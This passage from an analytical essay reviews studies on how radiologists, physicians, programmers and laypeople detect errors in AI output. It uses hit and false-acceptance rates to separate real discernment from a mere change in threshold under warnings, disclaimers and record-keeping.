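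How often readers repeated the AI's errors depended more on the kind of error than on the reader's seniority. By the same method, the AI missed about 51 cancers and wrongly flagged about 23 healthy women. Consultants accepted 14% of the false flags, senior residents 11% and junior residents 13%. But when the AI missed a cancer, consultants also missed it in 68% of readings, senior residents in 71% and junior residents in 79%. Seniority made a difference only for the missed cancers. In Kim and colleagues' aneurysm experiment, by contrast, false marks swayed mainly inexperienced readers. Many of the missed cancers may have been hard to see, so these figures don't show that the AI caused readers to overlook them.

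The AI's benefit was also more even across the groups than the diagnostic sensitivities suggest. Task d′, which also accounts for diagnostic specificity, rose by about 0.2 for consultants and senior residents and by 0.3 for junior residents. Consultants gained 2 points in diagnostic sensitivity (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 6.4), and the junior residents' gain of 4.7 points falls within that interval. The data therefore don't show that junior residents gained more than consultants, although the senior residents' gain of 8.7 points is above the interval. Because the AI session always came second, practice may have contributed to every group's improvement.

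### How luck can look like a benefit

Goh and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may explain why the residents gained more. Unusually high or low scores tend to be closer to average on a second measurement, because luck contributed to the first. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* points out that this can easily be mistaken for the effect of a program when there is no comparable control group. It is an unlikely explanation in Singapore, because the researchers grouped readers by rank and not by their scores in the experiment, and bad luck on these 500 cases did not determine who was a resident. The residents may have had more room to improve.

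The problem arises when researchers use the same scores to decide who is weak and to measure who improved. Suppose 100 radiologists all have a true accuracy of 80%, and an AI has no effect on them. Each reads 50 cases without the AI and another 50 with it. Their unaided scores will differ only by luck, with the lower half averaging about 75.5% and the upper half about 84.5%. With the AI, both halves will average about 80%, because luck on the first set of cases doesn't affect scores on the second. The "weak" readers will seem to gain 4.5 points and the "strong" ones to lose 4.5.

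To remove this false link with split sampling, the researcher ranks the radiologists on 25 of their unaided cases and uses the other 25 to measure the gain.

| Method | Half of the radiologists | Unaided score used for ranking | Unaided score used to measure gain | Score with AI | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cases | Lower | 75.5% | 75.5% | 80% | +4.5 |
| Same cases | Upper | 84.5% | 84.5% | 80% | −4.5 |
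| Split cases | Lower | 73.6% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Split cases | Upper | 86.4% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The ranking scores are more spread out with split sampling because luck affects a score based on 25 cases more than one based on 50. But a reader who was unlucky on the first 25 is no more likely than anyone else to be unlucky on the rest. Real radiologists also differ in skill, and a noisy ranking will make any true link between skill and benefit look weaker than it is, so researchers need to correct for this as well.

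### Who gained from AI on chest X-rays

Yu and colleagues (2024) analyzed data from the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, covering 140 radiologists, 324 patient cases and 15 diagnostic tasks, such as detecting a collapsed lung or a rib fracture. Some radiologists did better with the AI and others did worse, but neither years of experience, specializing in chest radiology nor having used AI tools before predicted who would gain. Unaided skill did not reliably predict it either when Yu and colleagues used split sampling, which measures skill and gain on separate cases. When they measured both on the same cases, weaker radiologists falsely appeared to gain significantly more.

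Radiologists who were better without AI still tended to be better with it. Both findings can be true because a radiologist's final accuracy depends on their accuracy without AI as well as how much AI improves it. If two radiologists are right in 85% and 92% of cases and AI adds one percentage point to each, the better one stays seven points ahead.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, extended the analysis to all 227 radiologists in the dataset and added a measure of calibration, or how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. Martin measured each radiologist's skill and calibration on all cases except the one used to measure the gain from AI. Average accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI.

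Less accurate radiologists gained slightly more, but the link was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). It was clearer when Martin compared radiologists with similar calibration. In that analysis, radiologists gained about 0.7 percentage points less for each standard deviation of higher accuracy, and about 0.5 points more for each standard deviation of better calibration. Radiologists who make many mistakes and know it have room to improve and a reason to consider the AI's advice.

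These links are small and somewhat fragile. Neither was significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists that Martin took from Yu and colleagues' published files. Calibration is also an average, so a radiologist who is 90% confident and 90% accurate overall counts as perfectly calibrated even if they are just as confident in the cases they get wrong. The result therefore suggests that self-knowledge helps people use AI, but doesn't show that they adjusted their threshold at the right moments.

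### Why the studies seem to disagree

Researchers define expertise so differently that the same doctor could be an expert in one study and a novice in another. Roser and colleagues' non-experts averaged 10 years in practice. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) classified physicians as senior if they were board-certified specialists or had practiced for more than five years. *White light computer-aided optical diagnosis of diminutive colorectal polyps* reserves "expert" for endoscopists with dedicated training, regular practice and audits of their performance. Using AI in routine colonoscopies, these experts were right in 85.8% of their confident diagnoses, compared with 80.1% for the other endoscopists, though the confidence intervals overlap.

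Rank and years of practice also don't measure skill well. The senior residents in Singapore initially found slightly fewer cancers than the junior residents. In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a radiologist with 26 years of experience improved significantly with AI, while one with 15 years, who had better unaided results, did not. Two people can't establish a pattern, but grouping them by years of practice would have suggested that AI helps the more expert reader.

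Pooling many studies doesn't solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised diagnostic sensitivity for fractures by 21 percentage points among junior doctors and 10 among senior ones. They call the difference significant, but the interval for senior doctors, −2 to 23 points, includes the junior doctors' average. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance in CT-Based Pulmonary Nodule* reports gains of 17.4 points for junior readers and 11 for senior ones. It warns against concluding that junior readers benefit more, because definitions of "junior" varied and only one study provided data on senior readers.

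The studies also measure different things. An AI's average benefit combines what readers gain when it is right with what they lose when it is wrong, so the group that benefits most on average can also be the most easily misled. Suppose novices gain 10 points from correct advice and lose 30 from wrong advice, while experts gain 3 and lose 10. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, novices gain 6 points on average and experts gain 1.7. If the AI is right only 70% of the time, novices lose 2 points and experts lose 0.9. So the Singapore residents' improvement is compatible with the large losses Dratsch and colleagues found when inexperienced radiologists received wrong suggestions.

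*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* reports a radiography experiment with students and qualified radiographers. Both groups became more accurate overall with AI feedback, but when the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6% and the radiographers' by 4.3%.

*Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that trainees diagnosing eye diseases changed 75.4% of their decisions when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 42.6% for experts. Experts may have a stricter threshold for switching, but part of the gap would arise even if both groups accepted correct advice at the same rate (H) and wrong advice at the same rate (F). Experts make fewer mistakes, so the AI is more likely to be wrong when it disagrees with them than when it disagrees with trainees. Suppose everyone accepts 80% of correct opposing advice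 and 40% of wrong opposing advice. If the AI is right in 90% of its disagreements with trainees but only 60% of those with experts, trainees will switch 76% of the time and experts 64%.

Finally, some groups are too small to represent experts in general. If true d′ varies between readers with a standard deviation of 0.4, the average for four consultants has a standard error of 0.2 even with unlimited cases. The difference between four consultants and nine junior residents would then have a margin of error of about 0.47, larger than the 0.40 difference calculated for Singapore.

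Researchers could make a better comparison by recruiting more experts and measuring everyone's unaided skill on a separate set of cases. They could then match senior and junior readers of equal skill and compare their H and F in disagreements with the AI. If the senior readers still had more discernment, they would have learned something from experience about judging advice, beyond how to read the image.

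## Reviewing written answers from language models

In most of the imaging experiments, the AI gave a single diagnosis or category, which the reader accepted or rejected. A language model's written answer can contain many claims, some correct and some wrong, so a reviewer may accept only part of it. The reviewer also has to find the error, because a vague sense that something is wrong isn't enough to correct the text.

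### Scoring an answer with ten claims

Suppose a language model summarizes a patient's hospital record in ten claims:

*A 71-year-old woman (1) came in on March 3 (2) with pneumonia (3) in her left lung (4). She is allergic to penicillin (5) and takes 5 mg of warfarin a day (6) for an irregular heartbeat (7). She received doxycycline (8), went home on March 8 (9) and needs a new X-ray in six weeks (10).*

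In the record, the pneumonia is in her right lung and the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, is 2.5 mg, so claims 4 and 6 are wrong. Three reviewers mark the claims they think are wrong.

| Reviewer | Claims marked | Verdict on the summary | Correct claims accepted | Wrong claims accepted | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 6 | Reject | 8 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 1 |
| L | 2 | Reject | 7 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
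| M | All ten | Reject | 0 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 2 |

Reviewer L objected to a correct date, and reviewer M objected to everything. A tester who scores only the verdicts would still credit all three reviewers with catching a faulty summary.

One solution is to treat each claim as a trial, so that H is the share of correct claims the reviewer accepts and F is the share of wrong claims the reviewer accepts. M's needless objections then count against M. The tester can instead keep the whole answer as the trial but give credit for a rejection only if the reviewer marks a real error. L then gets no credit, but M still does, so the tester also has to limit the number of marks or count the needless ones. Reviewers can also earn credit by guessing, since marking one of the ten claims at random finds an error 20% of the time, and marking two finds at least one error 38% of the time.

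The same reviewer can look lenient under one method and strict under another. Suppose a reviewer judges each claim independently, accepting 95% of correct claims and 50% of wrong ones. The test uses ten-claim answers, some with no errors and the rest with two.

| What counts as a trial | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 |
| The whole answer, rejected if any claim is marked | 60% | 17% | 1.22 | 0.36 |

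The reviewer rarely objects to a correct claim, but each error-free answer gives them ten chances to do so, and they mark something in 40% of those answers. They reject 83% of the flawed answers but find a real error in only 75%, because in 8% they mark only correct claims. Scoring by claim is better for measuring what a reviewer can detect, while scoring by answer, with credit for locating the error, suits a process in which one objection sends the whole text back.

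The tester should divide the answers into claims before the test, because adding obvious claims, such as the patient's age, will raise H. Judgments within an answer also tend to be correlated, since a reviewer who finds one error may become suspicious of the rest. If the correlation between judgments of two errors in the same answer is 0.5, 40 errors in 20 answers provide only about as much information as 27 independent errors.

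Whether reviewers notice omissions needs to be tested separately. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis distinguishes accepting something wrong, such as a duplicated routine, from failing to notice that something is missing, such as a test. If the hospital record also calls for a blood-clotting test within a week but the summary doesn't mention it, reviewers have no claim about it to mark. The tester can list the points a complete answer needs, remove some from the answer, and ask reviewers what is missing.

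### Programmers judging one claim at a time

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reviewers accepted correct output and how often they accepted wrong output. The 86 participants, two-thirds of them professional developers, judged assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a program's result breaks a rule. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assertions for 26 short Python functions. Each function had one correct assertion and one wrong one, so a programmer could not score well just by rejecting the assertions for difficult functions.

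The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.62 and a c of −0.33. They didn't have to say what was wrong, so they may have rejected some assertions for the wrong reason. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy, but each person judged at most ten assertions, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

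The results for individual functions varied widely:

| Function | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the elements that two lists share | 92% | 90% | 0.14 | −1.35 |
| Matching parentheses | 18% | 18% | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Checking a rule about whole numbers | 82% | 25% | 1.61 | −0.13 |

On matching parentheses, the programmers rejected 82% of the wrong assertions, but they rejected the correct assertion just as often. A tester who counted only the errors caught would mistake this for their best performance. Kaufman and colleagues singled out this function and others because their results were unusual, and each rate is based on only about 14 judgments, so the exact values are uncertain.

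Ten other programmers thought aloud while judging five of the functions. For the whole-number function, they could find the error by comparing the assertion with the function's description, because a requirement was missing. The wrong assertion about shared elements fails only when a list contains duplicates, so a reviewer has to think of such a list to catch the error. Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of their 50 judgments, and 7 of those 12 were wrong.

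A plain-language comment explaining what the assertion did made the programmers no more accurate. When the comment left something out, they were less accurate than with an exact comment, yet more confident than with no comment. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *To Believe or Not To Believe* that people checking data an AI had extracted from documents were less likely to detect errors when they had a language model's explanations.

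### Explanations of a skin diagnosis

The largest experiment on such explanations compared laypeople with physicians. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 laypeople whether skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was right about 10 of them. Participants received the AI's prediction alone or with a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by GPT-4V. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026.

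The laypeople's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI. The written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues did not report H and F, but we can estimate them by assuming unaided accuracy was 69.7% for both kinds of image.

| Help from the AI | Change when AI right | Change when AI wrong | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
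| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | 78% | 45% | 0.91 | −0.33 |
| Prediction with written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | 83% | 51% | 0.92 | −0.50 |

By this estimate, the explanations made laypeople more willing to accept the AI's answer without making them better at judging it. If the images the AI got wrong were also harder for people, both d′ values would be lower, but the gap in c would be about the same. The explanations raised average accuracy only because the AI was usually right. If people responded the same way to an AI with accuracy below about 61%, those given explanations would do worse than they would with no AI.

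The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They looked at images of many skin conditions and typed in up to three diagnoses. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The physicians' first choice was correct in 11.5% of cases without AI and about 33% with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever type of explanation they saw.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise acting as a "cognitive firewall". Laypeople use the explanation to form a belief, while physicians use it to test an existing hypothesis against clinical knowledge. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind.

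The physicians' results are weaker evidence of resistance to wrong advice than they seem. Their accuracy started at 11.5%, so wrong advice could lower it by at most 11.5 percentage points. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis also accepted an error, but their score didn't change. F is therefore unknown.

The physicians also made limited use of correct advice. When the AI was right, they put its diagnosis first at most about 42% of the time, which assumes that all their correct first choices came from these cases. They included it among their three diagnoses up to 75% of the time, so a strict threshold for changing their first choice could explain some of their apparent resistance.

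The researchers also gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. A lower threshold for accepting the AI's answers would produce this pattern. However, there is some evidence that the physicians were evaluating the explanations. Among those who saw written explanations, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI.

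Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were wrong on every case the AI got wrong. They found that deferential physicians had been less accurate without AI, but the definition makes this likely. With only two or three wrong predictions to judge, a physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still have about a three in four chance of counting as deferential.

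The researchers randomly assigned whether physicians made a diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's prediction and written explanation, so comparing the two orders gives a fairer test of the firewall account. The share of physicians who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's output first. This is what one would expect if physicians need their own diagnosis to check the AI against. But each combination of order and explanation had only about 19 physicians, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders.

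### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

Physicians in a randomized trial in Pakistan did much worse at diagnosing cases when some of the AI's advice was wrong, even though they had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

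Physicians who received only unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included planted errors, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

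These averages appear to cover all six cases. If the planted errors did harm only in the three altered cases, the losses there were about twice the averages. By the unadjusted figures, physicians would then have named the right diagnosis in about 62% of those cases, so many of them did not follow the wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some of the correct diagnoses may have come from physicians who never saw the error.

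The reasoning score measured the quality of the final answer, not which parts of the advice a physician accepted. *Trust or Verify* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025) describes the scoring, which gives points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that support or oppose them, and next steps. A physician who rejected a wrong diagnosis but kept a poor follow-up test would lose only some of the points. To calculate H and F, graders would also have to record which of ChatGPT's claims each physician kept.

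### Learning that an AI is wrong from its results

In the planted-error trial, physicians could compare the advice with a description of the patient. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians could discover the AI's errors only by observing what happened to their patients. The disease and the drug were fictitious, so medical knowledge didn't help. An AI labeled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the drug worked equally well for both groups. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient, then learned whether the patient had recovered. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group.

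The first experiment had 105 physicians and a drug that raised the recovery rate from 20% to 70%. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between these rates as the correct rating, so it was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Low sensitivity" | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
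|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | 0.91 |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 0.70 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | 0.95 |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0.69 |

Cohen's d measures the difference between two means in standard deviations, and values above 0.8 are usually considered large. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI and their opinion of this system's reliability did not significantly affect how they treated patients.

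Each physician had weaker evidence against the labels than the design suggests. A typical physician gave the working drug to about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 others. Recovery rates in groups this small would often differ by 14 percentage points by chance, so a physician who initially trusted the AI could reasonably still suspect a small difference between the groups.

Chance does not explain a rating of 67.6 for a useless drug. The "highly sensitive" ratings in both experiments are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so the physicians may have paid little attention to the patients they left untreated. In the second experiment, a typical physician left only about seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated. By following the labels, physicians lost the comparison between treated and untreated patients that would have revealed the error.

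Vinas and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have shown the same bias that the researchers had earlier found in the general public, or may have sensibly deferred to a classification system because they knew nothing about the disease. The experiments cannot measure discernment because every label was equally uninformative, so there was no correct output from which to calculate a hit rate.

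### Knowledge, visible errors and learning from outcomes

The experiments differ in what reviewers knew and in how they could have discovered an error.

| Reviewers | Relevant knowledge | Where the error was visible | Result with wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians judging skin images | Some, but 11.5% accurate unaided | The image | Little loss, but little to lose |
| Physicians with planted errors | Medical training | The case description | Score 14 points lower |
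| Physicians treating an invented disease | None | Only the outcomes of many patients | Followed the labels |
| Programmers | Python | The code and its description | Accepted 51% of wrong assertions |

Professional knowledge alone does not explain the differences. The participants in the planted-error trial were qualified doctors, and *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes the errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors. However, a qualified doctor may not know the answer to a particular case. The university also reports a trial in which 58 similarly trained physicians scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional online resources. If the physicians in the planted-error trial depended on ChatGPT as much, many would have had no firm diagnosis to compare with its advice.

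Whether an error is visible matters, but reviewers can still miss visible errors. The programmers had everything they needed on the screen, yet accepted half of the wrong assertions. They did much better when they could compare two lines of text than when they had to invent an example that would break the code. The amount of work needed to expose an error may therefore matter more than whether a reviewer could possibly expose it.

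Having to learn from outcomes probably made the task harder for physicians in the Spanish researchers' experiments, but they also had no relevant knowledge, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from each. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give physicians cases from inside and outside their specialty, with some errors that conflict with the case notes and others that can be detected only from patients' outcomes. Including a matched correct answer for every case would let the researchers calculate H and F for each combination. If specialists did better only on errors that conflict with the notes, their advantage would come from knowing the subject. If they also learned faster from outcomes, their advantage would extend to judging an unfamiliar AI.

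### Deciding whether to check

In all these experiments, participants knew that they had to make a judgment. At work, a reviewer first decides whether to check an answer at all, and accepts it by default if they don't. Suppose they check a share k of the outputs, chosen at random. Their rates in practice are then

H in practice = kH + (1 − k)

F in practice = kF + (1 − k)

Reviewer A from the earlier example accepts 95% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones in an attentive test.

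| Share of outputs checked | H | F | Errors caught (of 10) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 20% | 8 | 2.49 | −0.40 |
| 50% | 97.5% | 60% | 4 | 1.71 | −1.11 |
| 25% | 98.8% | 80% | 2 | 1.40 | −1.54 |

A is equally skilled at checking in every row, but the number of errors caught falls in proportion to the number of checks. A will therefore catch no larger a share of errors at work than in the attentive test. A's d′ will usually be no higher at work either, unless the workplace offers a useful warning sign that the test lacked.

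With long answers, the reviewer also has to choose which claims to check. A reviewer who has time to check only three of the ten claims in the hospital summary, and picks them at random, has a 53% chance of including at least one of the two errors and a 7% chance of including both.

Surveys suggest that many people don't check consistently. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never did. Only 13% said they always checked. These answers are self-reported and describe general use, and professionals may check more often when they are responsible for the result.

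Another 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious, absurd or contrary to what they knew. This saves time and works well for obvious mistakes, but Kelley and colleagues point out that it can fail when an answer's only errors are hard to detect. Experts may find more answers suspicious because they know more, but a wrong dose in an otherwise accurate summary may not make anyone suspicious. Telling people that AI makes mistakes may not be enough. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behavior.

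The effort of checking also discourages people from doing it. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said checking defeated the purpose of using AI to save time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Skilled reviewers may therefore be least likely to look for the errors that take the most skill to find.

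Evidence from actual use is patchier. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts about legal advice from AI. Only 17.3% of the posts mentioned independent verification, though some users may have checked without saying so. Incorrect or invented law or citations were documented in 13.1% of the posts. Saarland University (2025) reports that programmers paired with an AI assistant were more likely to accept suggestions without critically evaluating them than programmers paired with another person.

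An organization can estimate the effect of skipped checks by comparing the share of errors reviewers catch in an announced test with the share they catch when errors are planted unannounced in their ordinary work. The method requires someone to remove any missed errors before they cause harm. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors in the test but only 30% of similar ones at work. If the reviewer is equally skilled in both settings, they are checking about 38% of the wrong outputs at work.

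## Changing the threshold or the skill: warnings, records and interfaces

An organization whose reviewers let too many errors through can warn them about the AI, change the records it keeps or redesign their interface. Any of these might improve discernment or only raise the threshold. Both effects lower F, so a tester has to check H to tell which occurred.

Suppose a reviewer accepts 85% of correct outputs and 50% of wrong ones. After a change, the reviewer accepts only 35% of the wrong ones.

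| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | −0.52 |
| After, if only the threshold moved | 74% | 35% | 1.04 | −0.13 |
| After, if H stayed the same | 85% | 35% | 1.42 | −0.33 |

The last two rows differ by 11 percentage points in H. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, a tester needs a little over 200 judgments of correct outputs before the change and as many after it. Many experiments collect fewer, so "no significant fall in H" is weak evidence that discernment improved.

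### Telling people to be skeptical

The simplest intervention is an instruction. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), psychologists at Paderborn University had 61 students in a laboratory and 70 people online sort 216 images, first alone and then, in a second session, with advice from a simulated AI. Some participants sorted geometric shapes into two types, using rules they had to work out from examples. Others separated real photographs from AI-generated fakes. The AI was right about 90% of the time in the first third of the second session, then 75%, 60% and 45% of the time in successive blocks, and 90% again in the final third.

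The researchers told all participants that the AI performed very well but could make errors. They also told half of the participants that some errors might be obvious to a person and that intuition was a useful guide to the rest. They told this half to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

This instruction did not help. The AI's advice raised task d′ by 0.85 among people who received the instruction and by 0.89 among those who did not.

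Task d′ here measures how well people told the two kinds of image apart, so the researchers inferred reliance on the AI by calculating task d′ separately for trials with correct and wrong advice. Someone who copies the AI gets a very high task d′ when the advice is correct and a strongly negative one when it is wrong. Relying on the AI only when it is right raises task d′ on trials with correct advice without lowering it on the others. With correct advice, the skeptical group gained less than the other group, by an estimated 0.13, and the 95% interval for this difference excluded zero. With wrong advice, the skeptical group lost slightly less, by an estimated 0.07, but that interval included zero.

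These differences can be converted into discernment about the AI. When there are two possible answers, a person is right on a trial with correct advice if they accept it, and right on a trial with wrong advice if they reject it. If they don't favor either answer, their task d′ is 2z(H) on the first set and −2z(F) on the second. It follows that

d′ for the AI's output = ½ (task d′ with correct advice + task d′ with wrong advice)

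c for the AI's output = −¼ (task d′ with correct advice − task d′ with wrong advice)

By this conversion, the instruction had little effect on either measure, lowering discernment by about 0.03 and raising the threshold by about 0.05. That change in the threshold would reduce an 85% acceptance rate by about one percentage point. The Paderborn researchers also compared how often each group accepted the advice and how often they switched to it. The acceptance data were about 14 times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did, and the switching data were about 33 times more likely.

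The four experiments in the average had mixed results. The skeptical group did better only with shapes in the laboratory. It did worse with shapes online, tended to do worse with pictures in the laboratory, and did about the same with pictures online. Each experiment had only about 33 participants, divided between the two instructions, so chance could explain the variation.

Distrust that people developed on their own also had little lasting effect. Participants reported less trust and more distrust after the AI became much worse, and these ratings did not recover when it improved. But their task d′ did recover to its original value of 2.0, so they were apparently using the advice as before. People who reported more distrust gained less from correct advice and lost less from wrong advice, as they would with a stricter threshold.

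### Warnings that stay on the screen

People may forget an instruction they read once, but a disclaimer can appear with every answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested such a disclaimer with 400 people, who answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many beans were in a jar. They answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

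For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify the information. A second group saw highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high, and a third saw the model's reasoning without its final answer. The published rates for the logic questions cover only disagreements and convert directly into d′ and c.

| Advice on logic questions | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
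| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Of the three, only the disclaimer lowered F without lowering H. Bo and colleagues judged improvement by the ratio of H to F, which rose significantly with the disclaimer, from 1.17 to 1.62. This measure is risky because it also rises when people simply become stricter. For someone with a d′ of 0.5, moving c from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the ratio from 1.29 to 1.77.

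A stricter threshold does not explain the disclaimer's result, since H rose slightly. But the experiment used only two logic questions, and the gain in d′ is only about one and a half times its standard error. The result did not appear with the jars. If moving more than halfway toward the advice counts as accepting it, the disclaimer left d′ at about 0.57 and raised c from −0.56 to −0.36. Neither underlying rate changed significantly, but the pattern fits a slightly stricter threshold.

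*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports more encouraging results from three experiments with an AI that made a systematic error. In the first, participants learned how often the AI was wrong, and in the second they received a general warning. Both groups made fewer mistakes and followed the biased recommendations less than people without the information. In the third experiment, a general warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while the AI was advising them, but they repeated fewer of its mistakes when they later worked alone.

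These warnings may have worked better than the one in Paderborn because the AI's errors followed a pattern that people could learn. The Paderborn AI made its errors at random, so participants could catch one only by classifying the image correctly themselves.

The online game *Bad News* is meant to teach players to recognize manipulative news. *Re-examining the bad news game* concludes that it often makes people more reluctant to believe headlines, true or fake, but does not usually improve their ability to tell them apart. Two recent studies found improvements in that ability, but they were negligible. Researchers established this by plotting the acceptance of true headlines against the acceptance of fake ones at several levels of confidence. Training that only makes people stricter moves their results along the same curve, while training that improves discernment moves the whole curve.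 The same analysis would work for a course on reviewing AI output.

### Keeping the AI's result on file

A doctor who disagrees with an AI may worry about how the disagreement will look later. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether this worry affects doctors' decisions. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

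The radiologists first read the X-rays without AI. In the other three readings, they saw a result of "normal" or "abnormal" that they believed came from an AI, and the experimenter also read it aloud. The researchers had chosen the results, which were the same each time and wrong for 12 patients. In one session, they told the radiologists that the AI's result would be kept in the patient's file, and in another that it would be deleted. In the final session, the result stayed on file and a box marked the suspicious area on every X-ray labeled "abnormal". The analysis excludes one radiologist who had doubted the cover story.

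| Condition | Cancers missed when AI wrongly said "normal" (4 cases) | Needless follow-ups when AI wrongly said "abnormal" (8 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong results did far more harm than any of the measures prevented. Of the two kinds of error, deleting the result significantly reduced only needless follow-ups, and the box significantly reduced only missed cancers. All of these differences are based on very few decisions. Five radiologists made 40 readings of the eight healthy patients, so the fall from 86.0% to 80.5% amounts to about two readings.

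Deleting the result probably affects the threshold, because it removes a reason to agree with the AI whether or not it is right. If so, radiologists should also have accepted fewer of the 78 correct results when they expected them to be deleted. Comparing the two acceptance rates for those results would test this.

The box looks more like an aid to discernment. With it, radiologists recommended follow-up for more of the cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, and they accepted fewer wrong results. The box marks the spot to examine, which makes the AI's claim easier to check. But it never appeared on X-rays labeled "normal", so it could only indirectly have helped radiologists catch cancers the AI had missed. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that it saved effort on the flagged cases and left more attention for the others. Practice is another possible explanation, because the session with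 the box always came last, after the radiologists had already read the same X-rays three times.

The radiologists knew that no patient or court would see their decisions, so a real record could have a larger effect. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the stored images. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable when the physicians had rejected an AI's recommendation. Doctors who expect this have a legal incentive to agree with the AI.

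Deleting the results creates a serious problem, because a hospital that doesn't know what the AI recommended can't calculate H or F. The hospital could instead keep the results in a separate log for quality control, but doctors might worry about that record too.

### Showing evidence without a recommendation

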